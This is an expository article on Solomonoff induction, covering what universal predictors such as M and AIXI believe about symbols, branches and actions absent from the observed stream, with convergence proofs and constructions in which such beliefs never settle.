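# Off-sequence prediction and the counterfactual beliefs of Solomonoff inductors

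## What a universal predictor is and what it leaves unobserved

A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized predictor that receives a stream of symbols, usually bits, and assigns probabilities to each symbol before it arrives. It averages over every explanation of the stream that a computer program can express, giving more weight to explanations that take fewer bits to write down. Ray Solomonoff worked out the idea around 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gives each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) produce it. No real computer can carry out the full calculation. The theory serves as a standard for comparing practical methods and as the predictive part of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

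The best-known theorems about the inductor concern the stream it receives. If a computable process generates the stream, the inductor's probabilities approach the true ones. But much of what people want from a predictor lies outside that stream. A doctor who chooses between two treatments sees the result of one and would like to know about the other. The theorems, as they stand, do not cover such cases. Researchers call some of these cases "off-sequence", but they have used the word in more than one sense.

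### Hypotheses and their weights

Sequence prediction runs in rounds. At time $t$ the predictor has the history $x_{<t}=x_1\dots x_{t-1}$, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and then receives $x_t$. A hypothesis about the stream is a function $\nu$ that gives, for every finite string $x$, the probability $\nu(x)$ that the stream begins with $x$. The probability that $\nu$ gives to the symbol $a$ after the history $x$ is $\nu(a\mid x)=\nu(xa)/\nu(x)$. The predictor does not know the true distribution $\mu$, which generates the data.

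A Bayesian deals with this by mixing. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes the mixture as

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

where the prior weight $w_\nu$ expresses how much belief $\nu$ gets before any data arrive. After the history $x$, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight into a posterior weight,

$$w_\nu(x)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observed data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The prediction $\xi(a\mid x)$ is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

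A small example, used again below, shows the mechanism. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a stream of bits. Under "copy", a fair coin decides the first bit of each pair and the second bit repeats it. Under "noise", every bit is a separate flip of a fair coin. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1/2, and the history is 00 11 00 1. Copy gives this history probability 1/16, because only four of the seven bits are random, while noise gives it 1/128. The posterior weights are therefore 8/9 for copy and 1/9 for noise. The eighth bit is 1 with probability 1 under copy and 1/2 under noise, so the mixture gives a 1 probability 17/18.

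### The universal distribution M

Solomonoff's inductor is what results when the mixture contains every computable hypothesis. The most direct definition does not mention hypotheses at all. Take a universal machine $U$ that reads its input tape in one direction, has some tape for scratch work, and writes to an output tape on which it can never go back and change a symbol (a "monotone" machine). Feed it fair coin flips as input. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

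$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, so $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that the coin flips spell out $p$, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that no longer yield $x$ if their last bit is removed. Solomonoff explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) that this restriction prevents double counting.

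The other definition is a mixture of the kind above, with prior weights $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K$ is prefix Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program (one that marks its own end) that produces an object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can produce it, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes $K$ by at most an additive constant that doesn't depend on the object.

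The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, even though each program in the sum is deterministic and many hypotheses in the mixture involve chance. This is possible because a random input can begin with the description of a probabilistic hypothesis, and the coin flips after the description then supply its randomness.

$M$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print part of a string and then compute forever without printing more, and the probability of those inputs counts toward $M(x)$ but toward neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$. $M$ is therefore a semimeasure, meaning that $M(x)\ge M(x0)+M(x1)$, and the inequality can be strict. The mixture includes semimeasures because no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, as Hutter's 2007 paper recounts. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the class slightly to one that a program can list, the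 lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approach from below. The plain conditional probability divides $M(xb)$ by $M(x)$, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one. Normalization removes this shortfall by dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$ instead. The difference seldom matters on computable sequences, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, insist on the normalized form because the shortfall does not tend to zero on some sequences made of repeated bits.

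$M$ is not computable. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time a minimal program $p$ prints $x$. But we cannot know when to stop adding, because a program that has printed nothing new for a billion steps may still print the rest of $x$, and no general procedure can decide whether it will. Predictions are harder to approximate than $M(x)$ itself, since each is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio may rise or fall as the approximations to both increase.

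What the theory gets in exchange is dominance. No term in a mixture is negative, so dropping all terms but the true one leaves a lower bound:

$$M(x)\;\ge\;c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x,$$

with a constant $c$ that depends on the machine and not on $x$. The probability that $M$ gives to a history is the product of the probabilities that it gave to each symbol along the way. If $M$ kept giving the observed symbols much less probability than $\mu$ does, the product would fall through this floor. So it can do so only to a limited extent, and Solomonoff's bound on the total prediction error, which is proportional to $K(\mu)$, grows out of that observation.

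The inequality holds for every string, observed or not, but where $\mu(x)$ is zero the lower bound is also zero and places no constraint on $M(x)$. More generally, Bauwens and Kuznetsov define $M$ as any maximal lower semicomputable semimeasure, meaning one that dominates all the others, and these agree only up to constant factors. Predictions are ratios of the values of $M$, so two functions that stay within a factor of ten of each other on every string can still give very different predictions after a particular string. "The" universal distribution is therefore a family, with a member for every choice of universal machine. On the observed stream of a computable process, the data eventually override that choice, but it is not obvious that anything does so elsewhere.

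### Four things "off-sequence" can mean

If the eighth bit of the stream that began 00 11 00 1 turns out to be 1, at least four different questions about the stream could be called "off-sequence prediction".

1. What probability did the predictor give to a 0 as the eighth bit? (The missing symbol.)
2. What would it predict after a history that did not happen, such as 00 11 00 10? (The untaken branch.)
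3. If the first bits of the pairs follow no rule at all, does it still learn to predict the second bits? (The selected bits.)
4. If an agent picks the first bit of each pair and the world answers with the second, what does it predict for the answer to a bit that the agent did not pick? (The untried action.)

Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls the symbol $x_t$ that occurs at time $t$ in a given sequence on-sequence, and any other symbol at that position off-sequence. The 2003 conference version, *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, already used these terms and explained why symbols that do not occur matter. A function that assigned "probability" 1 to every symbol would score perfectly on-sequence but be useless, because a forecaster does not know beforehand which symbol will occur.

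This problem nearly disappears for $M$. The probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to at most one, so if the probability of the actual symbol tends to one, the others must tend to zero at least as fast. Solomonoff did not need a separate term for them, because the 2008 restatement of the convergence theorem measures the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of a 1 at each position, which is defined whether or not a 1 occurs.

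A predictor can easily lose this property. In the 2005 paper, Hutter looks at a predictor that replaces the sum over all programs with the single shortest one, which is close to how people usually state Occam's razor. He builds a universal machine on which one program of $s$ bits prints zeros forever, while nearly every other program of $s$ bits prints some particular number of zeros and then a one. After any run of zeros up to a length of about $2^s$, the shortest program that continues with a one is as short as the shortest program that continues with a zero, so the predictor gives both symbols a score of 1. With $s=64$, it gives the wrong symbol this maximum score $2^{64}-2$ times on a sequence of only zeros, while its on-sequence record is flawless. $M$ does well on the same machine because it averages over many programs. At step $t$, only one of the roughly $2^s-t$ surviving programs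 prints a one next, so the probability of a one is about $1/(2^s-t)$. Over the whole run, these probabilities add up to about $s\ln 2$, or 44 for $s=64$.

After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ predicts a zero with probability $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor (Hutter, 2007). This probability is below $1/n$ for most $n$, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions. $M$ therefore gives a break in the pattern a higher probability at step $2^{20}$ than at a nearby step whose number has no short description. The jumps cannot be too large or too frequent, because the probabilities have a finite sum over all $n$.

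### Branches the stream did not take

By contrast, no rule about sums connects the untaken branch to what the predictor observed. Hutter shifts toward this meaning in the 2007 paper, where he uses "off-sequence" for everywhere that a deterministic $\mu$ is zero. This includes whole strings that leave the true path, as well as single wrong symbols.

In the two-hypothesis mixture, copy allows the branch 00 11 00 0, the posterior weights are the same as before, and the mixture predicts another 0 with probability 17/18. But copy gives the branch 00 11 00 10 probability zero. Its weight therefore falls from 8/9 to zero, and the weight of noise, which the real data had reduced to 1/9, rises to 1. From then on the mixture predicts coin flips. If the mixture had included a third hypothesis, such as that the stream copies three pairs and afterward prints only zeros in second place, that hypothesis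 would also have strongly influenced the predictions. It is hard to ensure sensible beliefs about such branches because those beliefs come from the hypotheses that survive there, which may not include the one that gained its weight on the real stream.

It is unclear what a correct prediction would be on such a branch. The true conditional probability is $\mu(xa)/\mu(x)$, which is zero divided by zero if $\mu(x)=0$. The program that computes $\mu$ might supply an answer, if it contains a rule for continuing any history, but two programs can compute the same $\mu$ and contain different rules. When $\mu$ gives the branch a positive probability, the correct prediction is well defined, whether or not $M$ gets it right.

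*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) cites a convergence result that covers unlimited lookahead. Given the observed history, the largest difference between the probabilities of $M$ and $\mu$, over all sets of possible futures, tends to zero. Most of those futures will never happen, so the result does constrain some beliefs about unobserved events. But it applies only to predictions made from the history that occurred, and it bounds only absolute differences. If a future branch has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in a million is negligible in the bound but can make every prediction conditional on that branch badly wrong.

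### Rules inside a lawless stream

In the third question, all the symbols to be predicted occur, but their source is not computable. For example, the first bit of each pair might come from a process that no program can describe, even probabilistically, while the second bit copies the first. Hutter posed this as an open problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), remarking that any child would soon predict the second bits but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane took it up in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), noting that the standard theorem gives no guarantee when $\mu$ is not computable.

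The task is easy for the two-hypothesis mixture, because copy gains a factor of two on noise with every completed pair, whatever the first bits are. It is harder for $M$, which contains many more competing hypotheses. Suppose that the first bits are incomputable but have more structure than coin flips. Copy treats them as coin flips and gives a history of $n$ pairs the probability $2^{-n}$. A hypothesis that predicts the first bits somewhat better can get some second bits wrong and still end up with more weight. The lower bound that copy provides for $M$ is then far below the actual value of $M$ and no longer limits the errors. Later proofs were largely favorable for the normalized $M$, but they required a different kind of argument.

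The question has practical importance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that learning to classify is a special case in which the stream alternates between items and labels, and only the predictions of the labels matter. Their example is a program that distinguishes black-and-white films from color films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be enormously complicated, and the usual error bound grows with the complexity of both together.

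Solomonoff avoided this problem with what the 2008 paper calls operator induction, in which the predictor receives questions and gives probabilities for answers. One method predicts each question and answer together as a pair. The other mixes only over functions from questions to answers, so the predictor does not have to predict the questions, and the error bound depends only on the complexity of the answering rule. Solomonoff also saw an objection. If the system has answered many algebra questions with small errors and the questions then turn to linguistics, the errors seem unlikely to stay small. Solomonoff replied that they need not stay small for the theorem to hold, because a source that can answer questions about both subjects has a longer description than one limited to algebra, so the bound is higher and allows for new errors. This is correct, but it also shows that a long record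 of success in one area implies little about areas the questions never covered.

### Actions and AIXI

We need an agent to discuss untried actions. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt 2024) is the current textbook treatment, and *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt 2022) adapts the textbook's opening chapter. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, a number that measures how well things are going. A history is a string $a_1o_1r_1a_2o_2r_2\dots$. A policy gives probabilities for the next action after any history, and an environment gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action.

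AIXI is the agent that plans with a universal mixture of environments. Hutter's 2009 paper defines it in a single line, which is easier to read in two steps. Let $e_t$ stand for the observation and reward of round $t$ together, and let $e_{1:m}$ and $a_{1:m}$ stand for everything the agent receives and does over a lifetime of $m$ rounds. The first step gives each such lifetime a weight:

$$W(e_{1:m};a_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

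The second step uses the weights to choose the action in round $k$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m}r_t\Big)\,W(e_{1:m};a_{1:m}).$$

$W$ is the counterpart of $M$. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would return these observations and rewards if the agent took these actions. The sum in large parentheses is the reward still to come. In the alternating sequence of sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the best action at each step, assuming the agent will also act optimally later.

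In $W$ the actions enter as inputs to the program, so the mixture gives probabilities for what the environment does but not for what the agent does. Hutter names this as one reason that general performance bounds for AIXI are hard to prove. This also makes an untried action different from an untaken branch. Suppose that the agent has always picked 0 and the environment has always answered 0, so that the record reads 00 00 00, and the agent now picks 1. A predictor that treats the record as one stream has to treat the 1 as data, which rules out the program that prints zeros forever. In AIXI's mixture, the environment that answers 0 to everything assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions, so it keeps its weight after the 1, as does the environment that copies the agent's bit.

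Those two environments have predicted every round so far perfectly. The ratio of their posterior weights therefore still equals the ratio of their prior weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for each, and will stay the same as long as the agent picks 0. The maximum in the second formula runs over both actions, so AIXI has to compare 0 with 1 in every round, and it has only the prior to base that comparison on. If the prior leans toward environments in which a 1 brings a low reward, the agent picks 0 again and never gets the data that could correct the comparison.

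## Proofs of convergence and how far they reach beyond the observed sequence

Solomonoff's convergence theorem puts a finite limit on the inductor's total error over an infinite stream. At each step, take the difference between the inductor's probability and the true probability for every possible next symbol, square the differences and add them up. If a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the stream, then

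$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

up to an additive constant that depends on the universal machine. The symbol $\mathbf E$ stands for an average over the histories that $\mu$ might produce. Bauwens and Kuznetsov state the theorem for one of the two symbols in a stream of bits and get half this bound, because two probabilities that sum to one are always off by the same amount.

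For a process with a 100-bit description, the total is at most about 69. Each round in which $M$'s probability for some symbol is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 6,900, however long the stream runs. The theorem does not restrict when those rounds occur.

### Why the bound covers symbols that do not occur

For a deterministic sequence, the limit on errors follows from a short counting argument. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a predictor that always guesses the more probable symbol under $M$. Whenever the guess is wrong, $M$ gave the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the whole history falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability stays above $2^{-K(\mu)}$, up to a constant factor, so the predictor can make only about $K(\mu)$ wrong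 guesses.

The argument for random streams, as Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, sets it out, replaces the count of halvings with an average of logarithms. By dominance, $\ln\big(\mu(x)/M(x)\big)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every string $x$ that $\mu$ can produce (again leaving out the constant). The logarithm turns the product of the step-by-step probabilities into a sum, and the average contribution of step $t$, given the history so far, is the relative entropy

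$$d_t=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{M(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The relative entropy at each step is at least as large as the summed squared error at that step. The relative entropies add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so the squared errors do too.

Only one symbol arrives at step $t$ on any run, but $d_t$ averages over every symbol that could have arrived. A symbol with probability zero under $\mu$ adds no term to $d_t$, but any probability $M$ gives it leaves less for the possible symbols. If $M$ gives an impossible symbol 0.2, the possible ones share at most 0.8, so $d_t$ is at least $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22.

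A bound on average error could still allow a few runs with enormous errors, but Hutter reports in the 2007 paper that such runs are rare. Under the Hellinger distance, a closely related error measure that compares square roots of probabilities, the total error exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$ by more than 10 on fewer than one run in a hundred.

### Differences and ratios

It follows that the difference $M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})$ tends to zero with probability one for every symbol $a$, whether or not $a$ comes next. The ratio of the two probabilities tends to 1 for the symbols that occur, but Hutter gives a simple mixture in which it grows without limit for a symbol that does not occur.

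The mixture starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. The true one, $\mu$, gives a 1 at step $t$ probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$, and the other, $\nu$, gives it $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. Both fall so quickly that an endless stream of zeros has probability 0.45 under $\mu$ and 0.36 under $\nu$, so seeing only zeros is weak evidence between them. On that stream, $\nu$'s weight settles at about 44%. The $\nu$ term soon dominates the mixture's probability for a 1, which becomes roughly $0.44\,t$ times the true one. At step 1,000 the true probability is $5\times10^{-10}$ and the mixture's is about $2.2\times10^{-7}$, a tiny difference but a ratio above 400.

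For symbols that occur, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability is rarely large. If the mixture overstates a symbol's probability by a factor of 400, the symbol's true probability is at most 1/400, so it seldom occurs.

Whether this matters depends on the stakes. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the differences only need to be small, and Hutter proves that decisions based on the mixture incur little more total loss than decisions based on $\mu$. But suppose a 1 at step 1,000 would cost a billion dollars. The true expected cost is 50 cents, while the expected cost under the mixture is about 220 dollars. Someone who used the mixture to price insurance against that event would set the price far too high, even after a thousand steps of nearly perfect prediction.

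### A break in a run of ones

The sequence 111… shows in more detail what probability $M$ assigns to a symbol that never occurs. After $n$ ones, the probability of a zero, $M(0\mid 1^n)$, equals $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor. Hutter proves both the upper and lower bounds.

The lower bound comes from modifying any program that prints at least $n$ ones. An instruction added to the front runs the program until it has printed $n$ symbols, then prints a zero. The instruction has to specify $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, so the new program has $2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight of the old one, up to a constant factor. Every program that contributes to $M(1^n)$ has such a variant, so $M(1^n0)$ is at least $2^{-K(n)}M(1^n)$, up to a constant factor. For the upper bound, no sequence can begin with more than one of the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on, so the probabilities that $M$ gives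 them sum to at most one. A program can also approximate these probabilities from below. For any list of weights with a finite sum that a program can approximate in this way, the $n$th weight is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$.

Counting bits gives the size of the irregularities. To specify a typical number between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$, a program must encode how many binary digits follow the leading 1, which is 20, and then the 20 digits themselves. For $2^{20}$ it must encode only how many digits there are, because they are all zeros. The typical number therefore takes about 20 more bits, and $M$ gives a break after exactly $2^{20}$ ones roughly a million times the probability of a break after a typical number of ones in that range. The unknown constant factor could offset a good part of this, but it does not grow with the exponent, and for $2^{200}$ the same reasoning gives a ratio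 of about $2^{200}$.

Hutter admits that this looks odd but offers a partial defense. People did expect software to fail on January 1, 2000, because the date was a round number. We also seldom know exactly when a sequence began. Nobody knows how many times the sun has risen, for example, and averaging over the possible starting points would smooth out the peaks.

All these are probabilities of a break at one particular step. The probability of a break at any step after the $n$th is the sum of all the later terms, and it shrinks much more slowly. After a million ones, the sum still includes the term for $10^{10^{10}}$, a number that a very short program can specify. Because there are simple numbers beyond every $n$, the sum tends to zero more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. An inductor can therefore be almost certain about the next symbol but noticeably less certain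 about the whole future.

### Longer horizons

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about beliefs of this longer kind in 1962. It compares two probability distributions over infinite streams, here the true distribution $\mu$ and a predictor $Q$. The theorem has one condition, absolute continuity: every event with positive probability under $\mu$ must have positive probability under $Q$, including events that depend on the entire infinite stream. If this holds, then with probability one

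$$\sup_A\big|\,Q(A\mid x_{<t})-\mu(A\mid x_{<t})\,\big|\to 0 ,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. The name for this is merging of opinions. A Bayesian mixture of proper distributions that gives $\mu$ a positive weight $w_\mu$ meets the condition, because the mixture gives any event at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability.

Leike connects the theorem to the ratio $Q(x_{<t})/\mu(x_{<t})$, which also appeared in the proof of Solomonoff's bound. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a positive limit on almost every stream. If $Q$ and $\mu$ still disagreed noticeably about some future event, the ratio would probably change again as the relevant symbols arrived. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, $Q$ and $\mu$ can therefore disagree only slightly about future events.

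Accurate prediction of the next symbol does not guarantee accurate prediction of the entire future. Hutter discusses Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After $n$ ravens, all black, it gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$ that the next $k$ are all black. With $n=1000$, that is 0.999 for the next raven, 0.5 for the next thousand and 0.001 for the next million. The probability that every future raven is black remains zero, however many black ravens have been seen. The condition of Blackwell and Dubins fails here because a uniform prior gives no weight to the proportion being exactly one. A mixture that includes the hypothesis "always black" meets the condition, and Leike uses the theorem to show that the probability of the universal claim then tends to 1 if the claim is true.

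$M$ can be in Laplace's position when $\mu$ is not computable. Leike's example is a coin whose bias $r$ is an incomputable number. The events "the proportion of heads tends to $r$" are mutually exclusive for different $r$, so $M$ can give positive probability to only countably many of them. For all other $r$, $M$ assigns probability zero to an event that is certain to happen, and its beliefs about the infinite future never merge with the truth. Its predictions of the next flip are still good in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

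Even for a computable $\mu$, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not directly apply to $M$, because they proved it for proper probability measures and $M$ is only a semimeasure. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives next-symbol convergence from the theorem for mixtures of measures, but cautions that the merging-of-opinions interpretation is harder to make sense of for semimeasures. Leike states the merging result for $M$ directly and also describes a variant to which the theorem applies. This variant removes from $M$ the contribution of all programs whose output stops after finitely many symbols, then rescales the rest to sum to one. The result is a proper measure that still dominates every computable $\mu$ and therefore merges with all of them, but it is a slightly different predictor from $M$.

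Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) point out in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* that Solomonoff's next-symbol convergence can fail even on some Martin-Löf random streams, which are the streams that pass every effective statistical test for having come from $\mu$. Nobody has yet characterized the streams on which it holds. The exceptions together have probability zero, so they matter mainly to someone who wants a guarantee about one particular stream.

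### Rare branches

Merging bounds only the absolute differences between the inductor's probabilities and the true ones, so predictions conditional on an unlikely branch can still be badly wrong.

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the true and the predicted distributions over futures, given the observed history, and suppose that they differ by at most $d$ on every event. Let $B$ be a branch with true probability $P(B)=p$, and let $A$ be any event. Then

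$$P(A\mid B)-Q(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)-Q(A\cap B)}{p}+Q(A\mid B)\,\frac{Q(B)-P(B)}{p}.$$

Both numerators are at most $d$ in size, and $Q(A\mid B)$ is at most 1, so the conditional probabilities differ by at most $2d/p$. With $d=0.001$, the error on a branch of probability 0.1 is at most 0.02. On a branch of probability 0.001, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

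Grouping the terms more carefully removes the factor of 2, but no proof can improve the bound further in general. Suppose the branch has a true probability of 0.001 and a 1 always follows it. A predictor that also gives the branch a probability of 0.001, but is certain that a 0 follows, differs from the truth by at most 0.001 on every event, even though its belief about what comes after the branch is completely wrong.

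Since $d$ tends to zero, the bound eventually becomes useful for any branch whose probability stays above some fixed positive level, which is one reason exploration helps an agent. But there may be no way to tell in advance how long this will take. In the stream of ones, $d$ is at least the probability of a break at some later step, which shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. If a branch's probability falls as the history grows, $d$ may never become small relative to that probability. For branches with probability zero, the bound gives no information.

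$M$ can do better than this guarantee, but only up to a point. Suppose that a fair coin generates the stream, that $M$ has seen about a million flips, and that the next $k$ flips are all ones. The main alternative to "fair coin" on that branch is "fair coin until now, only ones from here on". Describing this alternative requires specifying the current step $n$, which takes at most about 29 bits for a number near a million, leaving aside the machine's constant. The alternative therefore starts with odds of roughly $2^{-29}$ relative to the fair coin, and each imagined 1 doubles them. After ten ones, a branch of probability 0.001, the odds are still only $2^{-19}$, and $M$ predicts the next flip almost perfectly. After forty ones the odds are $2^{11}$ in favor of the alternative, and $M$ predicts, as most people would, that the ones will continue. It gives another 1 a probability above 0.999,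 although the true probability is still 1/2.

If the stream did enter a rare branch, the errors there would also have a finite total. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a version of Solomonoff's bound that starts from an arbitrary history $x$. For a mixture $\xi$, the expected total of the relative entropies from then on is at most $\ln\big(\xi(x)/\mu(x)\big)+\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Entering a branch of probability $p$ raises this bound by at most $\ln(1/p)$. For $p=0.001$ that is 6.9, the same as if the description of $\mu$ were ten bits longer. Rarity therefore adds little to the bound for a predictor that observes the branch as it unfolds. But a predictor asked about a branch that did not happen has no symbols from it to learn from, and the errors in its first few predictions there, which may be the only ones that matter, can add up to the whole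 bound.

This mild, logarithmic penalty is a property of the exact mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask whether it also holds for a predictor that only approximates the mixture, as any trained neural network must. They take a string with low probability $q$ under the mixture and replace the next $N$ predictions along one continuation of it with coin flips. This adds at most $qN$ bits to the average prediction loss under the mixture, because the altered predictions are seldom used. With $q$ equal to one in a million, a predictor can make 10,000 consecutive predictions at random and still be within 0.01 bits of the ideal. In an environment that is certain to follow this path, its summed squared error is at least 5,000, whereas the exact mixture's is at most about 17 if the environment has a 25-bit description. Averaged over all environments according to their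 prior weights, however, the extra error is only of the order of 0.01 bits, so a test on typical data would not reveal the problem.

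## Constructions in which beliefs about unobserved branches never settle

Two hypotheses that give the observed stream the same probability at every step keep their prior odds forever, however much they disagree about other streams. The proof takes one line. After a history $x$, the odds between hypotheses $\nu$ and $\rho$ are

$$\frac{w_\nu(x)}{w_\rho(x)}=\frac{w_\nu}{w_\rho}\cdot\frac{\nu(x)}{\rho(x)},$$

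and if $\nu(x)=\rho(x)$ for every beginning $x$ of the stream, the last factor is always 1. When the symbols are bits and both hypotheses are proper distributions, agreement about the bit that occurs forces agreement about the bit that does not. All the disagreement then lies further along, on branches that the stream did not take.

A small change to the earlier example gives such a pair of hypotheses. Under "copy", the opening bit is a fair coin flip, and the rest of the sequence consists of pairs of bits in which the first is a fair coin flip and the second repeats it. Under "switch", the same happens if the opening bit is 1, but if it is 0, the second bit of every pair is the opposite of the first. If the opening bit is 1, then after a thousand pairs both hypotheses have assigned the history probability $2^{-1001}$, so the odds between them have not changed.

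The opening bit had an even chance of being 0, so this branch is not rare. The true distribution gives the branch a positive probability, so there is a correct answer about what would have followed. Merging of opinions does not help, because it concerns only continuations of the history that occurred, and this branch split off earlier.

There are two ways to get a belief about a past fork out of a mixture $\xi$. The first is the ordinary conditional probability $\xi(b\mid y)$, where $y$ is a history on the other branch. It is a fixed number. Nothing that arrives after the fork enters into it, so a million further symbols leave it exactly as it was. The second way uses the actual history $x$ to weigh the hypotheses and then averages their predictions on the branch:

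$$\sum_\nu w_\nu(x)\,\nu(b\mid y).$$

Observing $x$ can inform this average, because $x$ may refute hypotheses that also make predictions about the branch. But it cannot show whether copy or switch is true.

### After a break in a run of ones

$M$ contains far more than two hypotheses, but its beliefs about unobserved branches can still fail to settle. Let the stream be an endless run of ones, and consider the branch $1^n0$, which leaves the stream after $n$ ones. Each $n$ gives a new branch, but $M$ does not approach certainty about what follows the zero as $n$ grows, because its probabilities for a 0 and for a 1 both stay above a positive constant.

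The proof needs one upper bound and two lower bounds, with constants that do not depend on $n$. The upper bound comes from Hutter's analysis of breaks:

$$M(1^n0)\le C\,2^{-K(n)}.$$

For the lower bounds, Bauwens and Kuznetsov use dominance in the form $M(x)\ge c\,2^{-K(B)}B(x)$, which holds for every lower semicomputable semimeasure $B$. Let $B$ be the distribution that is certain of $n$ ones followed by zeros forever. A program for $B$ consists of a description of $n$ and some fixed instructions, so $K(B)$ exceeds $K(n)$ by at most a constant. Since $B(1^n00)=1$, it follows that $M(1^n00)\ge c_0\,2^{-K(n)}$. The same argument with $n$ ones, a zero and then ones forever gives $M(1^n01)\ge c_1\,2^{-K(n)}$. Dividing by the upper bound, we get

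$$M(0\mid 1^n0)\ge\frac{c_0}{C},\qquad M(1\mid 1^n0)\ge\frac{c_1}{C}\qquad\text{for every } n.$$

The term $2^{-K(n)}$ cancels. The branch is improbable because specifying where it leaves the stream takes information, and both continuations need that same information. Normalizing $M$ does not help, because it shrinks the denominator and so can only raise the two probabilities.

The proof only rules out certainty in the limit. It does not determine how large the constants are, so after the break $M$ might assign a probability of 0.6 to a 1, or 0.999999, and the value may vary with $n$.

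The same reasoning covers longer continuations. Let a random process choose $n$ with probability $2^{-K(n)}$, print $n$ ones and a zero, and then print whatever a universal machine produces from coin flips. This process gives $1^n0y$ the probability $2^{-K(n)}M(y)$, and $M$ dominates it, so there is a constant $c$ with

$$M(y\mid 1^n0)\ge c\,M(y)\qquad\text{for all } n \text{ and } y.$$

Every continuation therefore keeps at least a fixed fraction of its prior probability, however long the run of ones.

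Most people would react differently. After a million ones and a single zero, they would blame a random fault for the zero and expect the ones to resume, more confidently the longer the run had been. $M$ includes this explanation among its hypotheses, as a coin that shows a zero with probability $2^{-20}$. Describing the coin requires specifying the number 20, and the coin then gives any particular run of between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$ ones, followed by a zero, a probability that corresponds to about 22 bits. A program that switches to zeros at exactly that step must also specify the number 20, and then 20 further binary digits. The two explanations therefore need about the same number of bits in total, and both totals grow together as the run gets longer. If the break comes after exactly $2^{20}$ ones, the program that switches to zeros does not need the further digits, and it outweighs the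 random fault by a factor of roughly a million, ignoring constants.

In the list of open problems, Hutter also gives a lower bound of $2^{-K(t)}$ on the probability of the wrong symbol at step $t$ for sequences other than all ones. The derivation above works for any computable sequence, with constants that depend on the sequence.

### What a correct answer would be

The discussion so far has used "never certain" in place of "never correct". But on the branch $1^n0$ the true conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so it is unclear what $M$ should be certain of. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from Kevin Kelly, says that a predictor would "go into a coma" after a history to which it gave probability zero. $M$ still makes a prediction on $1^n0$, because every history is consistent with some of its hypotheses.

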